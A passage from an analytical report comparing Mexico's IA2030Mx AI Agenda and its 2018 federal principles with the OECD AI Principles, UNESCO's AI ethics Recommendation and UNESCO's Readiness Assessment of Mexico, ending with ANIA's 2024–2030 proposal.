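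It is also unconfirmed whether the coalition intended to adapt the OECD AI Principles to Mexico. This is plausible because IA-MX 2018 had named the OECD as a forum where Mexico should lead on AI, but published descriptions of the Agenda do not mention such an aim.

### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD AI Principles consist of five principles about values, which apply to anyone who develops or operates AI, and five recommendations to governments. The OECD summarises the values-based principles roughly as follows:

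1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet.
2. Human-centred values and fairness: designers should respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity, and include safeguards such as human intervention.
3. Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and be able to understand and challenge its results.
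4. Robustness, security and safety: systems should work reliably and safely throughout their lives, with continual assessment of the risks.
5. Accountability: those who develop, deploy or operate a system should answer for its proper functioning.

Mexico's adherence is a political commitment. OECD Recommendations are not legally binding, but the OECD says members consider them to carry "great moral force" and adopt them when they are ready to commit to the principles. Mexico made a second such commitment in June 2019, when the G20 adopted principles drawn from the OECD's. Both date from López Obrador's first year in office, after much of the federal government's digital work had stopped, so the government could evidently endorse principles abroad without doing much at home.

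Mexico also belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, which merged its work with the OECD's in 2024. According to the IFT, the combined partnership promotes human-centred, safe and trustworthy AI in line with the OECD's principles.

OECD members revised the Principles in May 2024, partly in response to generative AI. They kept the five-part structure but strengthened the fourth principle so that people can override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The second principle now covers misinformation and disinformation, with a proviso about respecting freedom of expression. Members also referred explicitly to environmental sustainability, specified more of the information that developers should disclose, and asked for more cooperation on risk between the companies that supply and use AI.

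In January 2026 the OECD followed this with a due diligence guide for companies. Secretaría de Economía's *Boletín núm. 00004* (2026) describes it as the first international instrument to combine the AI Principles explicitly with standards of responsible business conduct. The coalition's agenda dates from 2020, so the fair comparison is with the 2019 text, without these additions.

### How the Agenda compares

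This comparison rests on published descriptions of the Agenda as a whole, so the coalition may have covered subjects that they do not mention.

| OECD principle (2019) | What descriptions attribute to the Agenda | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Inclusive development, less inequality, more competitive companies, fewer social and environmental risks | Match, in the general aims |
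| Human-centred values and fairness | An analysis of four rights and constant review of the human-rights approach | Match, with some added detail |
| Transparency and explainability | "Transparency", in a table that merges the Agenda with the 2018 study | Uncertain, with nothing on explainability |
| Robustness, security and safety | A theme on data, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity | Possible match on security, outside the ethics chapter |
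| Accountability | "Responsibility and obligations", in the same merged table | Uncertain |

The match is closest on human rights. In the 2019 text, OECD members listed privacy, equality and non-discrimination but mentioned freedom only in general terms. The coalition wanted an analysis of freedom of expression, which OECD members did not name until 2024. It also wanted the human-rights approach to change as technology advanced, whereas the OECD's continual assessment covers the risks of particular systems. However, no description of the coalition's proposals includes a safeguard like human intervention.

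One of the Agenda's themes has cybersecurity in its title, which is evidence that the coalition dealt with cybersecurity. The coalition may also have dealt with robustness and safety, but the title is not evidence of that. In the hypothetical housing program, cybersecurity would help to stop an intruder from changing applicants' incomes. It would not prevent absurd scores when an official entered a yearly rent as a monthly one, which is a failure of robustness, or protect a family whom the program wrongly left in a building close to collapse, which is a question of safety.

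The evidence on accountability is weaker than it appears, because García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez's label, "responsabilidad y obligaciones", closely resembles a 2018 federal principle about defining the responsibilities and obligations of everyone involved in a system. Their "equity and social welfare" also resembles the federal principle that makes social welfare the main goal of AI. These phrases are common in policy documents, so the resemblance may be a coincidence, but it is another reason not to treat the table's labels as the coalition's own words.

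The Agenda's other themes resemble the OECD's five recommendations to governments, which cover research and development, digital infrastructure and data, the policy environment, skills, and international cooperation. The first four have obvious counterparts in the Agenda. Those four themes were already in the 2018 study, a year before the OECD adopted its list, so the resemblance does not show that the coalition organised its work around that list. The theme that the coalition added, Mexicans abroad, concerns the country's own diaspora rather than cooperation between governments.

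### The 2018 federal principles

When the OECD and CAF compared Mexico with the five principles in their 2022 review, they used the 14 federal principles from 2018, not the Agenda. They sorted them as follows:

| OECD principle | 2018 federal principles |
|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Make social welfare the main goal; help vulnerable groups to share the benefits; monitor and evaluate impacts |
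| Human-centred values and fairness | Protect people's will and freedoms; give priority to safety, integrity and dignity; reduce discriminatory bias in data and models; let people appeal to a human who can correct a decision; build in consent and personal control over data |
| Transparency and explainability | Explain decisions, benefits and risks to users; share as much information as confidentiality allows; publish the results of evaluations |
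| Robustness, security and safety | Reduce risks continually and prepare responses; protect user data, especially sensitive data; give priority to safety, integrity and dignity (listed a second time) |
| Accountability | Define the responsibilities and obligations of those who design, develop, implement and use the technology |

The federal government was more specific than the OECD in places. Under its principles, a family that lost a housing benefit could appeal to a person with the power to correct the decision, and the public could read the results of the program's evaluation. The principles cover robustness and accountability less fully. None of the table's entries under robustness requires a system to work reliably in unusual conditions, and the entry on accountability divides up responsibilities without naming anyone to enforce them.

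The mapping shows that the two sets of principles are similar, but it does not show that Mexico implemented the OECD's. The federal government published its principles the year before the OECD adopted its own, and left office in December 2018. The reviewers also rated every country that adheres to the OECD AI Principles at least "demonstrates solid commitment" for legal and ethical frameworks, so Mexico's adherence guaranteed it that rating or higher regardless of what its agencies did.

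The OECD and CAF acknowledged this limit, writing that adhering to principles is probably necessary for trustworthy AI but not sufficient, and that principles have to become part of how governments make decisions. Of 11 governments that answered their survey, seven considered the lack of guidance on ethical data use a strong or moderate barrier. Several of those seven had adhered to the OECD's principles or written their own.

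The reviewers probably left the Agenda out of the mapping because its official status was unclear. The review is evidence only about the 14 federal principles, which are not the coalition's. It does not show that the Agenda aligns with the OECD AI Principles.

### What UNESCO asks for

UNESCO's *Recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2021) is also non-binding, but it is longer than the OECD text and recommends much more government action. It is based on four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies.

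UNESCO's Recommendation sets out ten principles. Four overlap with the OECD's: safety and security, fairness and non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, and responsibility and accountability. The other six are proportionality and doing no harm, sustainability, privacy and data protection, human oversight, public awareness and literacy, and adaptive governance with many participants. Some of these six also appear in the OECD text, but UNESCO gives each its own heading. Proportionality has the strongest consequences, because it requires a government to justify using AI at all and prohibits using it for social scoring or mass surveillance.

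UNESCO then turns the values and principles into recommendations in eleven policy areas:

- ethical impact assessment;
- governance;
- data policy;
- development and international cooperation;
- the environment and ecosystems;
- gender;
- culture;
- education and research;
- communication and information;
- the economy and labour;
- health and social well-being.

The breadth of UNESCO's Recommendation reflects the organization's responsibilities. *Diez recomendaciones de la UNESCO sobre ética de la inteligencia artificial* (Morandín-Ahuerma, 2023) notes that the text pays special attention to culture, education, science, information and communication. The paper's title refers to ten recommendations, but UNESCO's ten items are principles, and its detailed recommendations are in the policy areas.

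The environment is the area where the coalition came closest to anticipating UNESCO's Recommendation. One of the Agenda's aims was to limit present and future environmental risks, although the published descriptions do not explain how. UNESCO is more specific, asking governments and companies to assess AI's carbon footprint, energy use and the effects of extracting its raw materials. The coalition may have taken the idea from the 2019 OECD text, which also mentions protecting natural environments.

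The Agenda matches UNESCO's Recommendation only partly, at best, on impact assessment. UNESCO asks governments to introduce assessments that identify an AI system's effects on rights, vulnerable groups and the environment, along with ways to prevent harm and monitor results. These assessments apply to individual systems, whereas a single national study would satisfy the coalition's request for an analysis of four rights. The federal government's Impact Analysis Guide was a closer precedent for UNESCO's assessments than anything attributed to the Agenda.

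On gender, UNESCO asks for dedicated public funding and a gender action plan within national digital policy. The coalition's concern with equality and non-discrimination would cover women in principle, but no description of its agenda includes measures specifically for them. UNESCO also recommends using AI to preserve endangered and indigenous languages. The descriptions include no specific measures on culture either, a notable gap in the record for a country with 68 recognised indigenous languages.

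The coalition was arguably ahead of UNESCO on governance. Its call for constant review resembles UNESCO's adaptive governance, and it brought several sectors together to write the Agenda. But UNESCO also expects marginalised groups to take part, and Ricaurte and colleagues found them largely missing from the coalition's process.

### The Readiness Assessment of Mexico

UNESCO designed the Readiness Assessment to show governments what they still need to apply its Recommendation. It examines a country's laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and technical infrastructure, but does not test AI systems. The Mexican organisation Centro-i applied the method for UNESCO's *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), combining published statistics and international rankings with 18 discussion groups on six themes. More than 250 people and organisations,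 including legislators, officials, academics, companies and civil-society groups, contributed after an open call.

ANIA requested the assessment in June 2023, two months after launching in the Senate, and collaborated on it, so it helped produce the diagnosis that would support its own proposals. The assessment was therefore not an independent audit, though many of its findings rest on outside data and ANIA's involvement does not make them wrong.

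The central finding was that Mexico had no AI strategy in force and no instrument to guide ethical adoption. The constitution and ordinary laws already protected equality, privacy and access to technology, but without a national plan there were no practical mechanisms to apply them to AI. It was also unclear which authority was responsible for what, and the federal budget had no line specifically for AI.

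Mexico scored 8.33 out of 100 for strategy in the 2023 Latin American AI Index, against a regional average of 35.41. In the Government AI Readiness Index, it placed 22nd of 35 OECD countries in 2017 and 68th of 193 countries in 2023. All 13 countries ranked below Mexico in 2017 had overtaken it by 2023. This is a better measure of the decline than the two positions, which are not directly comparable because the 2023 list is much longer.

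The assessment was much more favourable about privacy and access to information. Mexico ranked second of 138 countries for its legal right to information, and UNESCO described the system under INAI as solid. INAI has since been abolished, so this part of the assessment is out of date.

Inequality was a more persistent problem. Women made up 32% of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2023. Indigenous languages had very little presence online, which makes training data that reflects the country's diversity hard to collect. Poor people and groups that had historically faced discrimination also struggled to access justice, so a right to challenge an automated decision might be of little use to them.

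UNESCO made 24 main recommendations in four steps: map the AI ecosystem, put the legal framework in order, design the institutions, and issue a national strategy. Five come under ethics, responsibility and inclusion:

- train everyone involved in AI on bias, gender and human rights;
- adopt policies to reduce digital violence against women and other vulnerable groups, and to prevent the use of AI to sexualise women and girls;
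- consider banning AI systems that pose high risks to human rights, as the European Union has done;
- analyse the effects of AI on political campaigns;
- use AI to improve access to public services.

UNESCO's more detailed recommendations on bias go beyond training and call for marginalised groups to be represented at every stage, from creating data to training and using a system. UNESCO also called for certification that covers bias and transparency, and recommended its own Ethical Impact Assessment tool for AI that governments develop or use. It accepted self-regulation only within a framework of binding obligations and legal consequences. This is stricter than any known position in the Agenda, which was a voluntary initiative.

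At least one Mexican state, Guanajuato, has tried to put UNESCO's guidance into practice. The OECD's database describes a roadmap for the state that moves from learning and engagement to deploying useful systems, and then to leadership in ethical innovation.

### ANIA's proposal and the Agenda

The assessment was meant to guide ANIA's work directly. ANIA had asked UNESCO for technical support to identify what Mexico needed in policy, regulation and ethical standards, and to design ways of governing AI. ANIA then presented its proposed agenda for 2024–2030. The OECD's entry for that proposal gives little beyond the title and the fact that nobody has evaluated it, so it is hard to tell how many of the 24 recommendations ANIA adopted.

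There are some signs of common ground. ANIA's working groups stressed the need for an AI "sandbox", a controlled setting where regulators and developers can test new approaches, and UNESCO's assessment also recommends sandboxes. According to the news outlet Vocero, Senator Alejandra Lagunes, who led ANIA's work, presented the conclusions of six working groups and proposed that regulation be based on ethics, human rights and innovation. Under ethics she included responsible development and use, data integrity, and algorithmic transparency. But the alliance and UNESCO worked together throughout, so either could have influenced the other.

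In the assessment's history of Mexican AI policy, UNESCO credits IA2030Mx with creating the first national AI agenda from the "collective intelligence" of more than 400 people. The figure is a useful indication of scale, but it does not distinguish those who drafted the text from those who answered a consultation. A footnote in the same history cites the 2018 study but gives the web address of the coalition's 2020 Agenda, another case of the two documents being confused.

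UNESCO attributes its recommendations to the discussion groups, the experts consulted and Centro-i, and does not present them as a continuation of the coalition's work. It is unclear whether ANIA's proposal even credits the Agenda. The OECD's entry on the Agenda names ANIA among those responsible for implementing it, which implies some continuity, but ANIA later wrote its own agenda.
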